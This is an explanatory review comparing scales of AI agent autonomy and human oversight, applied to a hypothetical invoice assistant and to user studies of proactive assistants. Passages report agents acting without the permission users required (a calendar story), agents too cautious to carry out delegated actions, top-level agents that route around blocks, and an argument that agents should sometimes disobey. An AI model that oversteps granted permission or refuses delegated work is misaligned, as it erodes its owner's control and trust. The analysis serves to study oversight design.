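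Mirsky requires an agent at level 3, unlike those at lower levels, to decide when to hand control back to a person. The surgical robot does this when it recognises that it can't handle bleeding and calls for help before making things worse, whereas the robot vacuum that gets stuck under a sofa and waits does not. The driving levels also have a handover at level 3, but they emphasise the person who must be ready to take control.

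Mirsky's broader argument is that agents should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk into traffic. An agent needs much the same self-knowledge to judge when to refuse an order as it does to judge when to give up control.

Even a familiar product can be hard to place on a scale of autonomy. Mirsky's list puts at level 1 a grammar checker that changes nothing unless the user approves. Mirsky later observes that grammar checkers now often correct errors without permission, but still puts them at level 1. Under a literal reading of the definitions, automatic correction of a well-defined kind of mistake looks more like level 2.

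### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade the user's role rather than the AI's. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be a person or another AI agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and run the job, call on the agent for parts of it, and take or ignore its suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan, share out the tasks, change the agent's work directly and take over at any time |
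| 3 | Consultant | Comment on the plan, answer questions, state preferences, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Name in advance the actions that need approval, confirm or refuse them, and supply things like passwords when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

They illustrate all five levels with one agent, keeping its model, tools and computer the same. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared. At level 2, the user might leave the reading to the agent and analyse the data personally. At level 3, the agent does the work and asks what the user wants from the final report. At level 4, the agent has already chosen a short document with bullet points and only asks the user to confirm.

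*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by how much the user takes part in the work, so an agent can take the initiative and still be at the lowest level. At level 1, the user opens a search engine and the agent suggests some queries without being asked for them. The user is still planning the research, and nothing happens until the user accepts a suggestion. The paper uses the word "initiative" at level 3, but there it means that the agent leads the planning and execution of a task the user has already requested.

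Level names are a poor guide when comparing these scales. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for the AI's role at level 2, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang use it for the user's role at level 3. Feng and colleagues also call the user an "operator" at level 1, but they class OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent that controlled a web browser, as a level 2 agent.

The top levels of the two scales differ. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI knows when to consult people. At the top of the user-role scale, the agent cannot consult people, and when blocked it keeps trying or finds another route. An excellent assistant that asked its owner one well-chosen question a month could therefore be at level 5 on Morris and colleagues' scale, but no higher than level 4 on the user-role scale.

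### Finding the level in the code

Cihon and colleagues tried to assign levels without running the agents. They read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and graded each on five attributes. The first two concern an application's potential impact, and the other three concern oversight. Three researchers did the grading, and the last column gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

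| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code the agent writes | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A sealed-off container | The host computer and the internet | 0.60 |
| Order of steps | Fixed in advance | Flexible, up to a maximum number of turns | No maximum | 0.67 |
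| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |

Much of the grading consists of looking for particular settings. AutoGen's setting for human involvement is `human_input_mode`, which can be ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER. Eight of the ten applications received the highest grade for actions, and seven received the highest grade for human involvement.

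The method costs little and avoids the danger of running an unknown agent. Raters agreed reasonably well overall, at 0.64. They agreed least on actions, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework, where a rater may miss them. The low figure for actions may also somewhat understate how well the raters agreed. When nearly every application belongs in the same category, raters will often agree by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

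A setting can also give the wrong impression of an agent's autonomy. An agent set to ALWAYS asks for input after every step, but it may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. That is closer to Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 than to their level 5. Two of the applications combined one sub-agent that consulted a person with others that never did, so whether each application "has a human in the loop" depends on which sub-agent one looks at. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept code inspection as a preliminary check but argue that it misses how the user and the agent actually interact.

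### Measuring how much help an agent needs

They propose an assisted evaluation instead. The tester picks a set of tasks and a pass mark, then runs the agent with no help. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user is available in the next round to give level 4 help, such as approving and rejecting. Each later round adds the help that belongs to the next level down, until the agent passes. The user records the help given, and the tester assigns the level from that record. A tester with a good guess at the level can save time by starting in the middle.

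Suppose the joinery's owner tests an agent on 40 old invoices for which the right response is now known, and sets the pass mark at 90%, or 36 correct responses. The scores are invented.

| Round | What the owner may do | Correct responses | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 26 | No |
| 2 | Approve or reject each letter, and supply passwords | 31 | No |
| 3 | Also answer questions and state preferences | 37 | Yes |

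In the second round, the owner rejects some bad letters and the agent tries again, succeeding on five invoices it had failed. In the third, the agent can ask whether the owner promised a customer anything by phone. It then succeeds on six more, so it is at level 3.

The agent's level depends heavily on the pass mark. The same scores would put it at level 4 with a pass mark of 75% and at level 5 with a pass mark of 60%. A pass mark is easy to justify if the tester bases it on the harm a mistake would do, but then the level partly reflects the tester's tolerance for mistakes.

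A more basic difficulty is that the test measures how much help the agent needs to do well, while the scale grades how much user involvement it is designed for. An agent's level by design can therefore be higher or lower than its level by the test. If the owner deployed this agent with no way for it to ask questions or for the owner to step in, it would be level 5 by design, but it would mishandle about a third of the invoices. A better model might score 38 without help, which is level 5 by the test, but be level 4 by design because the owner still insists on approving every letter.

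In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues had already distinguished self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The assisted evaluation measures something close to self-sufficiency, and the user roles describe self-directedness.

The test is still worth running, because the gap between an agent's designed level and its needed level is informative. An agent that needs a consultant but has only an observer is likely to cause an accident, and one that needs no help but must ask about everything may be wasting its owner's time. The three researchers suggest that outside bodies could use the test to certify the highest level at which an agent may run. I would want those bodies to report the two levels separately.

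### Asking experts to judge

The most common method is for someone who knows the system to read the definitions and pick a level. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents of Chaos* for agents they had built on OpenClaw. They placed the agents at level 2 of Mirsky's scale, and Mirsky was on the team and could advise on what the levels mean. The agents could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. Getting stuck and waiting did not count as the handover that level 3 requires.

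An agent's level depends heavily on the choice of scale. Failing to consult the owner keeps an agent at level 2 on Mirsky's scale, while an agent that seldom consults its owner tends to rank higher on the scale of user roles. The label "level 2" also sounds fairly harmless, even though the agent can run commands on a computer.

Experts need a rule for rating systems that do well in one area and badly in another. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) uses the lowest level, so an agent at level 3 in running experiments but level 2 in reasoning and forming hypotheses is at level 2 overall. This is a sensible way to stop developers from overstating what a system can do, but it would be a poor way to judge danger, because the area with the least supervision is usually the main concern.

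### The case against levels

One complaint is that levels give only an order. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, going from 5 to 6 makes the owner's silence count as consent instead of refusal, while going from 8 to 9 changes only when the computer reports back. The steps are not equal, so an average of two levels is meaningless. Sometimes even the order is unclear. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways of finding information is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on what kinds of action the approval covers.

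For many purposes, it is enough to rank the levels. A firm can decide, for example, that no agent above level 3 may access the payroll. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. This works as long as the level is only one part of the assessment. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run at level 5 without harming anyone, which is a good reason to grade impact separately, as Cihon and colleagues do.

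Placing systems on a single line of levels also implies that more automation means less human control. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for the view that a system can have a lot of both, and consider this compatible with their own scale. Such a system is harder to fit into the user roles. For example, an agent might handle every invoice without help but let the owner edit its work or take over at any time. The owner has all the powers of a collaborator but doesn't need to use them. At Level 5, the agent doesn't need the user and the user can't intervene, so this agent, which is probably what most owners would want, has no obvious place.

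The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, found in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that levels of autonomy had not helped designers much, because they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. The Board also objected that levels implied a vehicle could stay at one level for an entire mission. A drone might fly itself to an area, search it with an operator's help, then wait for an order before doing anything else, and no single level describes all three phases. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly argued that a machine can be self-sufficient at one task and helpless at another.

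This seems right as a criticism of grading whole systems, and the usual response is to grade something smaller. Parasuraman and colleagues had already split the work into four functions, and the driving levels apply to one feature at a time. Morris and colleagues expect developers to use different levels of autonomy in different circumstances. But detail makes a scale harder to use. If the joinery's assistant did six kinds of task, grading four functions for each would produce 24 grades, and the owner would probably read only the first few. A reasonable compromise is to grade separately only the tasks where a mistake would be expensive, such as sending payments.

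Osmond and Jego (2026) make a more radical objection in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that it is a fallacy to treat autonomy as a matter of degree because the agent loop and tools make an agent architecturally different from a chatbot. On this view, a chatbot does not become an agent however much human supervision is reduced, and a scale that puts both on one line hides the most important decision, the developer's choice of loop, tools and permissions.

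Running in a loop makes a real difference to what a model can do. A smaller model with a loop and access to a bank account can make payments that a large model without tools cannot. Levels based only on whether a person is absent would not capture this difference.

But the objection still leaves room for degrees of autonomy among systems that have a loop. Feng, McDonald and Zhang keep the model, tools and environment the same in their example and still describe five quite different arrangements. Osmond and Jego themselves describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and running a tool. By their own account, then, two agents with identical loops can differ greatly in autonomy, because a developer can require that step for every tool, for payments only, or for nothing. It makes more sense to ask first whether a system has a loop and what its tools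 can do, and then to grade how much a person takes part.

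## Where rule-triggered assistance falls on the scales

The same rule starts versions A, B and C of the invoice assistant on the same morning for the same invoice, yet the three fall far apart on the scales of autonomy. Rule-triggered assistance therefore has no single place on those scales.

### Five versions on three scales

The table places all five versions on Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and the Hugging Face scale of control flow.

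| Version | Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | User's role (1 to 5) | Hugging Face (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed reminder | 8: it sends the email, and the owner finds out only by looking | 5, observer: the owner can read the sent folder or switch the rule off | Off the scale: it has no model |
| B: drafted letter | 5: the letter goes out if the owner approves | 4, approver: the owner accepts or rejects the draft | 1, simple processor: the text goes into the drafts folder whatever it contains |
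| C: agent loop on a rule | 5: the response goes out if the owner approves | 4, approver: the agent does the work and the owner confirms the result | 4, multi-step agent: the model picks each step and decides when to stop |
| D: suggestions only | 4: it selects an action, which the owner may or may not take | 1, operator: the owner does the work and can ignore the suggestion | 4, multi-step agent: the model decides what to read and whether to go on |
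| E: acts alone | 10: it decides whether to act and whether to mention it | 5, observer: it never asks the owner | 4, multi-step agent: the model picks the steps but writes no new code |

Some of these entries depend on small details. Version A drops to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's list if it copies the owner in on every reminder. Version B looks more like level 2 on the scale of user roles if the owner can rewrite the draft, because a user at that level is a collaborator who can freely modify the agent's work. A version of E that always sent a receipt would have no exact place on Sheridan and Verplank's list, because the only level at which the computer decides whether to act also lets it decide what to report.

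Of the ten possible pairs of the five versions, only B and E are in the same order on all three scales, with B below E. For four pairs, the order reverses between scales. Version A is above B, C and D on Sheridan and Verplank's list and on the scale of user roles, but below them on the Hugging Face scale. Version D is below B on the first two scales but above it on the Hugging Face scale. Each of the other five pairs is tied on at least one scale.

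Version A's position varies the most between scales because the user-role scale measures only whether a person takes part while the assistant is working. The owner takes no part while A runs because they made every decision when writing the rule, and no part while E runs because the model makes the decisions. Both versions get the same grade, so a fixed rule can reach the top level of autonomy without a model deciding anything. A firm that chose its controls by level alone would apply the same controls to its payment reminders as to an assistant that negotiates debts.

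The Hugging Face scale, by contrast, measures how much the model decides but not whether a person must approve its actions or what it can affect. D, which can only send the owner a message, therefore gets the same grade as E, which can pay suppliers.

None of the three scales handles initiative well. The model chooses the timing in D but not in C, yet D ranks below C on two of the scales and equal to it on the third. Sheridan and Verplank mention initiative only at level 10, which a system that only makes suggestions can't reach.

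### Four grades instead of one

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each system four grades from 0 to 5 instead of a single number. Together, the grades make up the system's "agentic profile".

- **Autonomy** is how far the system can act without outside direction, on levels adapted from those for self-driving cars.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can change its surroundings. The grade combines the size of its impact with the kind of environment, which may be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world through people. A minor impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a mediated environment and 3 in a physical one.
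- **Goal complexity** runs from pursuing a single goal directly (1), through breaking a goal into parts (3), to generating goals and interpreting vague ones (5).
- **Generality** runs from one task (1) to everything that people can do with their minds (5).

A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language model from 2024, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. The car is ahead on autonomy and efficacy and the language model is ahead on generality, so neither is clearly more of an agent.

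Applying the same definitions to the invoice assistant gives roughly these profiles:

| Version | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Versions A and E share a level on the scale of user roles but differ on all four grades here. At Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy level 1, a system can do one automated task while a person directly oversees everything else, which fits the reminder well. A strict reader might even give A a 0, the level for a system that can act only as its owner dictates.

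The profile also leaves out some differences. Versions A and B have identical grades, although B needs approval and A doesn't. Initiative has no grade of its own but affects two others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy partly because a person has to start each task, and a system that generates its own goals scores higher on goal complexity.

Bank payments are also hard to grade for efficacy, because they are not physical and no person has to carry them out. Version E gets a 3 by analogy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded partly on its ability to act directly through other software.

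A profile describes a deployment, so the same model can have several profiles. If the owner gave version C a tool for making payments, its efficacy would rise even though its rule stayed the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest reassessing each deployment regularly.

### Autonomy, agency and what can be undone

A simpler scheme uses two axes. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, designed theirs for regulated settings such as public offices. One axis is autonomy, adapted from the five user roles. The other is agency, which has five levels of its own:

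1. The system reasons about text that someone gives it.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a form checker.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It makes outside changes that are expensive to undo, such as payments and final filings.

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on the tool and on how hard the result is to undo. Approval belongs to the autonomy axis. If the owner of the joinery approves a payment to the wrong supplier, the approval does not make the money any easier to recover.

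Versions B and C are at level 4 on both axes, since they write to a drafts folder and wait for approval. Version E is at level 5 on both. Version A is at level 5 for autonomy, and arguably for agency too, because nobody can recall a sent email. That would put A, a program of a few lines, alongside E in the category that Safin and Balta call the "transformative agent" and consider the hardest to deploy. A's agency level drops to 4 if a follow-up apology counts as an easy way to undo a reminder. Either way, A fits badly, because each level normally includes the abilities of those below it and A can neither reason nor read. The example also shows that an irreversible action can do very little harm.

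Version D is harder to place because its autonomy depends on what counts as the task. D does all of the work if the task is to watch for problems, but if the task is to get bills paid, the owner does nearly all of it and D offers advice. Safin and Balta describe an "autonomous monitor", which scans new legislation and posts briefings for a supervisor, as having high autonomy and read-only agency. Version D does much the same with invoices, yet it was at the lowest level on the original scale of user roles. D is also hard to place because paraphrases of level 1 differ from the original scale, which allows an agent at that level to make unrequested suggestions. Both Safin and Balta and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* describe a level 1 agent as acting on command, which D never does.

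The two axes are also connected in practice. People catch fewer mistakes as autonomy rises, so Safin and Balta argue that a highly autonomous system is reliable only if limited to what the model can handle alone. A read-only monitor can run unattended, while a tool that updates official records should wait for a person to start each step. They sketch this trade-off as curves and don't claim a formula for it.

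### Trigger and depth

Of these schemes, only the design space from Oh and colleagues has a separate dimension for what starts the work. The trigger can be a user's request, an outside event, or the agent's own review of the situation. The other four dimensions are intervention depth (prepare, suggest or execute), whether the help concerns the user's current task, how soon the user will need it, and whether the agent does the work while the user is busy or away.

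Trigger and depth are enough to sort most of the invoice assistants:

| | Starts on an event | Starts from the agent's own review |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggests** | B and C | D |
| **Executes** | A | E |

This table separates A from E, which the user roles could not do, and C from D, which the Hugging Face scale could not do. But it puts B and C together, because no dimension covers how much of the run the model controls. Version A also fits slightly awkwardly, because Oh and colleagues define the trigger as whatever prompts a search for useful work, and a fixed reminder doesn't search for anything.

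Their experiments give some reason to think ability and depth are separate. They ran 23 combinations of model and harness through simulated scenarios lasting 7 to 10 days, and scored both the quality of the work and how often the agent went as far as the user preferred. The correlation between the two was only 0.34. When GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned as much as possible, its quality score rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its two trust scores levelled off. The users were simulated, and the scores measure how well agents behave, not how designers set them up. Still, the joinery's owner probably shouldn't expect a better model to learn by itself when to stop at a suggestion.

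### Why a trigger firing is not enough

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper by João Dias Ferreira, asks what has to happen between an event and an action before the action counts as the system's own initiative. The answer is a gate. An agent has standing commitments, such as getting the firm's invoices paid, which lie dormant most of the time. When the situation makes one of them relevant, the agent estimates how ready that commitment is to become behaviour and compares this with a threshold:

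```
a commitment may surface when   readiness > threshold
```

The threshold rises when an interruption would be unwelcome, the matter is sensitive, the action is risky or the agent is unsure. It falls when the matter is urgent or waiting could do harm. If several commitments pass the threshold, the agent serves the one that the situation calls for most.

Suppose version D has two things on its mind, with invented numbers:

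| Time | Owner | Threshold | Readiness: customer's unpaid bookcase | Readiness: timber merchant's bill, due today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | At the table saw | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Neither passes, and the model keeps watching |
| 12:30 | At lunch | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Both pass, and the model takes up the timber bill |

Passing the gate means only that the situation calls for a decision. The agent then chooses among the things it is allowed to do, which include asking a question, waiting and doing nothing. It may therefore stay silent either because nothing passed the gate, as at nine o'clock, or because it decided not to speak. At lunchtime, for example, the model might consider the timber bill, notice that half the oak has not arrived, and decide to say nothing until it does.

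Version A has no such gate. By nine o'clock on day fourteen, the rule has already determined whether, when and how to act. Ferreira calls such behaviour "triggered", which is neither commanded nor proactive. This is a third position in the dispute over whether a rule written in advance counts as a request. On this view, a standing rule authorises an action but doesn't command it, because a command is an instruction to act now. If a timer only starts the model so that it can check the situation, any action that then passes the gate is still proactive.

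Ferreira also sets a minimum for being an agent at all. The system must have all five of these, at least in part:

1. commitments that last
2. a view of the current situation
3. an appraisal of how much things matter
4. a choice of behaviour within limits
5. feedback that changes what it does later

A scheduled rule has no appraisal and no feedback, so Ferreira classes it as a "delegated system", which carries a person's authority without being an agent. Adding conditions doesn't make it an agent. For example, a rule might forward a message because the sender is on a list of important people and the calendar shows a meeting. The rule uses stored knowledge about its owner, but it tests a fixed condition and doesn't assess how much the message matters.

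Version A does not meet this standard, and neither does B, because B's model only works on the text it receives. Version C probably does, like the coding agent in Ferreira's examples, because it weighs what it has found before choosing a response. Versions D and E meet the standard and also have a gate. Version E is at the top of two of the three scales, but here it is a delegated agent, because Ferreira calls a system "autonomous" only if nobody can revoke its authority.

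Ferreira reports no experiments and leaves developers to decide how to calculate readiness and the threshold. Unlike Horvitz's formula, Ferreira's account gives no number for the threshold, only a list of what should raise or lower it. Whether a system meets the minimum for an agent can also depend on one debatable judgement. Ferreira gives a simple chatbot and a chat assistant with memory and tools the same scores except on appraisal, which is absent in the chatbot and partial in the assistant. That difference alone makes the assistant an agent and the chatbot only a system. Ferreira accepts that such borderline cases need a reliable scoring procedure, which doesn't exist yet.

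### Three tests for a single action

An owner who wants to know what kind of assistant just emailed a customer is unlikely to work through any of these schemes. Three questions drawn from them are quicker, and they apply to one action at a time:

1. Could someone have listed the possible actions in advance?
2. Could the system have stayed silent after the event?
3. Who could have predicted this action?

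The question about listing comes from an old observation about reactive agents that Lassiter and Bent repeat, which is that a system running purely on condition-action rules can act only in situations its designers considered in advance. Version A's list has one entry. The owner of version C can list its tools but not its runs, because four tools and eight steps already allow 65,536 sequences (4 to the power of 8), before counting the search terms and the wording of letters. Both lists are worth checking, since the list of tools shows the worst the assistant could do and the list of runs shows whether a person chose what it actually did.

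The question about silence comes from Tang and colleagues' definition of proactivity. Sending nothing because a written condition was false doesn't count as silence here. Version A sends nothing to the customer who has already paid for a door, but only because the owner wrote a rule that excludes paid invoices. To apply the test, the owner can check whether a written condition explains each past run that ended without a proposal. This works only if the software also records the runs in which nothing happened, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model decided to wait or never checked.

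Prediction is the easiest test to try. The owner can write down what the assistant will do with ten old invoices and then run it. If the rule alone was enough to predict every result, the initiative came from whoever wrote the rule. If the owner also needed to read the emails, the model is adding some judgement of its own. The test is whether the behaviour could have been predicted from the rule. A wrong prediction doesn't show that the assistant has initiative, because people often mispredict simple rules. When a model writes the rule, as in FARM, a user who saves it unread could have predicted its behaviour but didn't choose it.

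Version C gives different answers at different points in the same run. The table below uses the cracked-tabletop run and adds the refund for the double charge.

| Part of the run | Could someone have listed it? | Could the system have stayed silent? | Who could have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 09:00 on day fourteen | Yes | No | The owner, when writing the rule |
| Searching the correspondence | The tool, but not this search at this point | Yes, it could have stopped after the bank records | Anyone who had read its instructions could have guessed |
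| Drafting an apology | Yes, as one of a few kinds of letter | Only if its instructions allow it to propose nothing | Someone who had read the emails about the crack |
| Proposing the refund | Not as a response to this invoice | Yes | Nobody who knew only the rule |
| Sending the apology | Yes | No, the owner decided | The owner |

People control both ends of this run, since a rule starts it and an approval step ends it. Safin and Balta call this kind of pause a checkpoint, because it always comes at the same step, whatever the agent has produced. They contrast it with escalation, in which the agent itself decides when to stop and ask. Version C leaves open what the agent does between the rule and the checkpoint, and the refund belongs to that part of the run. In a similar example from Ferreira, an agent follows a command to send a report and also proactively points out a clash in the calendar.

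### A midpoint or a combination of settings?

Rule-triggered assistance seems to fall between a person doing everything and an agent doing everything. This placement fits the order in which many firms adopt the technology, and version B looks like a midpoint.

But if rule-triggered assistance were a halfway point, every rule-triggered system would sit in roughly the same place. A, B and C all wait for the same rule, yet their positions range from the top of the scale of user roles to below the bottom of the Hugging Face scale. Suppose the owner made a sixth version by giving C a payment tool and removing the approval step. It would still be rule-triggered, because it would start only on day fourteen, but it could do far more damage than D, which has all the initiative but can only talk.

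A single line could still work if the other settings rose and fell together, because one number could then represent them all. Safin and Balta's argument suggests that they often shouldn't. In a well-designed system, more autonomy usually comes with less agency, so a scale that assumes both rise together will misplace such systems.

"Rule-triggered" means only that a person decided in advance when the system would act. Rule-triggered systems can still differ in who chooses the action, whether anyone must approve it, and what the system can access.

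The main difficulty with this answer is that researchers don't agree on the full list of settings. Safin and Balta use two dimensions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel four, and Oh and colleagues five. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around a different five, including the ability to learn and consistency over time, and Ferreira scores 21 elements. A long list is also slow to apply because each entry needs its own judgement. For most purposes, the four questions about timing, choice, approval and reach are probably enough. They distinguish all five versions of the invoice assistant, which none of the three scales can do.

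A single line is good enough when only one setting changes. For example, the owner might keep version C's rule, model and tools but go from approving every letter to approving only those about invoices over £500, and then to approving none. Each step reduces the owner's part in the work, and the user roles describe the change well.

It is also good enough when only one question matters. An owner planning a fortnight's holiday may just want to know whether the assistant will get stuck waiting for an answer. The owner can tell correctly from the user roles that neither A nor E will, since neither waits for anyone. The roles are much less useful if the owner comes home to an angry customer and has to work out whether to rewrite a condition, change the model's instructions or take away a permission.

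## What users accept from an assistant that acts first

If version E agrees sensible instalments with a customer, the joinery's owner might be grateful for the time saved or angry that nobody asked. No scale of autonomy predicts which reaction the owner will have. The best evidence on how users react comes from simulated users, written stories and programmers at work.

### Matching the depth a user wants

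Oh and colleagues compared ability with depth using Proactivity-Gym, a test made up of ten simulated scenarios on subjects such as shopping, travel and research. Each scenario has three simulated users who have the same needs but delegate differently.

In the shopping scenario, a user called Jordan asks the price of a monitor. The agent has to work out that Jordan also needs a cable, which brings the total to £160. The "Reviewer" version of Jordan wants to approve even a saved plan. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, and the "Operator" has authorised the purchase. Placing the same order is therefore right for the Operator but wrong for the other two.

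A fixed program decides whether the simulated user approves each request, and a language model only words the reply, so an agent can't gain extra permission through persuasion. Each of the 23 combinations of model and harness ran every scenario three times with every simulated user.

Claude Opus 5 did best, matching the user's preferred depth in 52.4% of cases, averaged across its two harnesses. The other models averaged between 39% and 51%. Qwen 3.5 2B, a tiny model that did little useful work, scored about 42%, which makes the best score less impressive.

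Agents were often too cautious. When the user had delegated an action, agents made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46%. This seems to contradict Pei and colleagues, whose annotators found that help went too far about twice as often as it fell short. Perhaps models keep poor track of permission, so they ask when they already have it and go ahead when they don't. But the two tests also used different models and scenarios.

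### Why the model judges missed the mismatches

Two language models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also read each run and rated how much the user would trust the agent. They gave Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, although it chose the wrong depth nearly half the time. Across all runs, their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the work but at only 0.23 with the match in depth.

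Much of this is probably due to the judges' instructions, which are to rate five qualities: how understandable, competent and reliable the agent seems, how attached the user would feel to it, and how much faith the user would have in it in new situations. None of these directly covers whether the agent went too far or stopped too soon. An agent that asks the Operator for permission every time can get high ratings because it is easy to understand, accurate and perfectly consistent, even if it gets the depth wrong on every task.

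The two judges' trust ratings correlated at 0.89, but this agreement is little reassurance because both judges worked from the same instructions.

### Trust after an unrequested action

Oh and colleagues also showed written stories to 30 people, 24 students and six professionals. In one story, someone who keeps putting off language revision connects an agent to a calendar and tells it always to ask before adding a session. The agent asks on day two, but on day four it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it has done. The slot is free and the details are correct, so the agent's only fault is not asking.

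When the quality of the work was equal, participants chose the agent that respected the user's preferred depth in 88.3% of comparisons. They did this about as often when the user's preference differed from their own (90.6%) as when it matched (85.7%). They seem to have judged the agents by the user's instructions rather than their own taste.

In other comparisons, participants had to choose between an obedient agent whose work had gaps and a disobedient one whose work was complete.

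| What the user had told the agent | Chose the obedient agent | Chose the disobedient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| Go ahead without asking | 15.0% | 85.0% |

Most participants would accept a needless question in return for better work, but not an unauthorised action. This fits the earlier calculation, in which acting requires more certainty than suggesting. It also makes the model judges' failings somewhat less serious, since many of the mismatches were needless questions. But one participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

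Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent ignored a user preference it had previously respected. It rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went back to respecting the preference. In the story with a single breach in the middle, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though participants rated the agent's final action 4.71 for appropriateness.

The exact figures may not carry over to real use, because participants judged written stories in which the breach was hard to miss. The survey also reminded them of their earlier ratings, which may have exaggerated the changes. A real owner might never notice that version E had skipped a question, or might be much angrier because the money was real. Three ratings over a simulated week also can't show whether trust would recover after a month of good behaviour.

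In three stories from the same study, immediate help would have used up something the user needed. For example, a job applicant had ten points of AI usage left and needed eight to finish an application, but the agent would have spent six on a different document. Participants would accept this kind of help in only 26.7% of cases, even though it was correct. In 97.8% of cases, they would accept help prepared while the user was away, even if it needed correction.

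Much of that gap reflects how bad the first offer was. In a fairer comparison, immediate help needed only ten minutes of review, used nothing the user needed and put no deadline at risk. In 64.4% of cases, participants still preferred to have the work done while the user was away. One participant who preferred immediate help wanted to be able to correct the agent if it went wrong.

The agents in Proactivity-Gym were poor at this kind of scheduling. Each scenario included two competing tasks, one of which could wait. Opus 5 dealt with the urgent task and explicitly put off the other in 51.7% of runs, and every other model averaged less than 20%.

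### Programming assistants that speak first

Studies of programmers give better evidence about timing, because the participants used working assistants. In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions.

The basic proactive version offered three suggestions when the student had stopped typing for five seconds, but at most once every 20 seconds. It also responded immediately if the program produced an error. The second version could preview how a suggestion would change the code. The third waited only five seconds between offers and made five suggestions at a time.

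Students completed 12% to 18% more of the sub-tasks with all three versions than with ordinary chat. Of the students, 90% preferred the basic version to ordinary chat and 80% preferred the one with previews, but only 47% preferred the persistent one. An assistant can therefore make people more productive even if most of them don't prefer it to ordinary chat. Timing may not be the only reason fewer students preferred the persistent version, because it also made more suggestions at once and lacked some of the prompts that guided the others.

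A bigger flaw in the comparison with ordinary chat is that only the proactive versions could see the student's code, so some of the gain may have come from reading the code rather than from speaking first.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students each do three tasks, using a different version of the same assistant for each. One version waited for requests and one acted first. The third also acted first, but used its own cursor to show where it was working and kept separate conversations beside the relevant lines of code. There was no significant difference between the versions in how quickly the students finished.

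The designers chose six events that could trigger the proactive versions, such as the user running the program, pasting several lines or doing nothing for 30 seconds. The model then chose from a list of responses, which for most events included staying silent.

Participants took about 19 seconds to understand each response when the assistant was proactive, compared with 34.5 seconds when it wasn't. But they rated the proactive assistant much more disruptive on a scale from 1 to 7.

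| Version | How disruptive it was | How aware participants were of what it was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for requests | 1.56 | 6.56 |
| Acts first | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Acts first and shows where it is working | 3.78 | 5.44 |

The cursor and separate conversations may have helped, but the differences between the two proactive versions were small enough to be due to chance.

The assistant stepped in 398 times. Participants used the help in 53% of cases, ignored it or didn't notice it in 35%, and found it disruptive in 12%. They responded most often after pasting several lines (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). Inactivity was a poor signal, because people who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Comments could also mislead the assistant, since some participants wrote them as notes to themselves rather than instructions.

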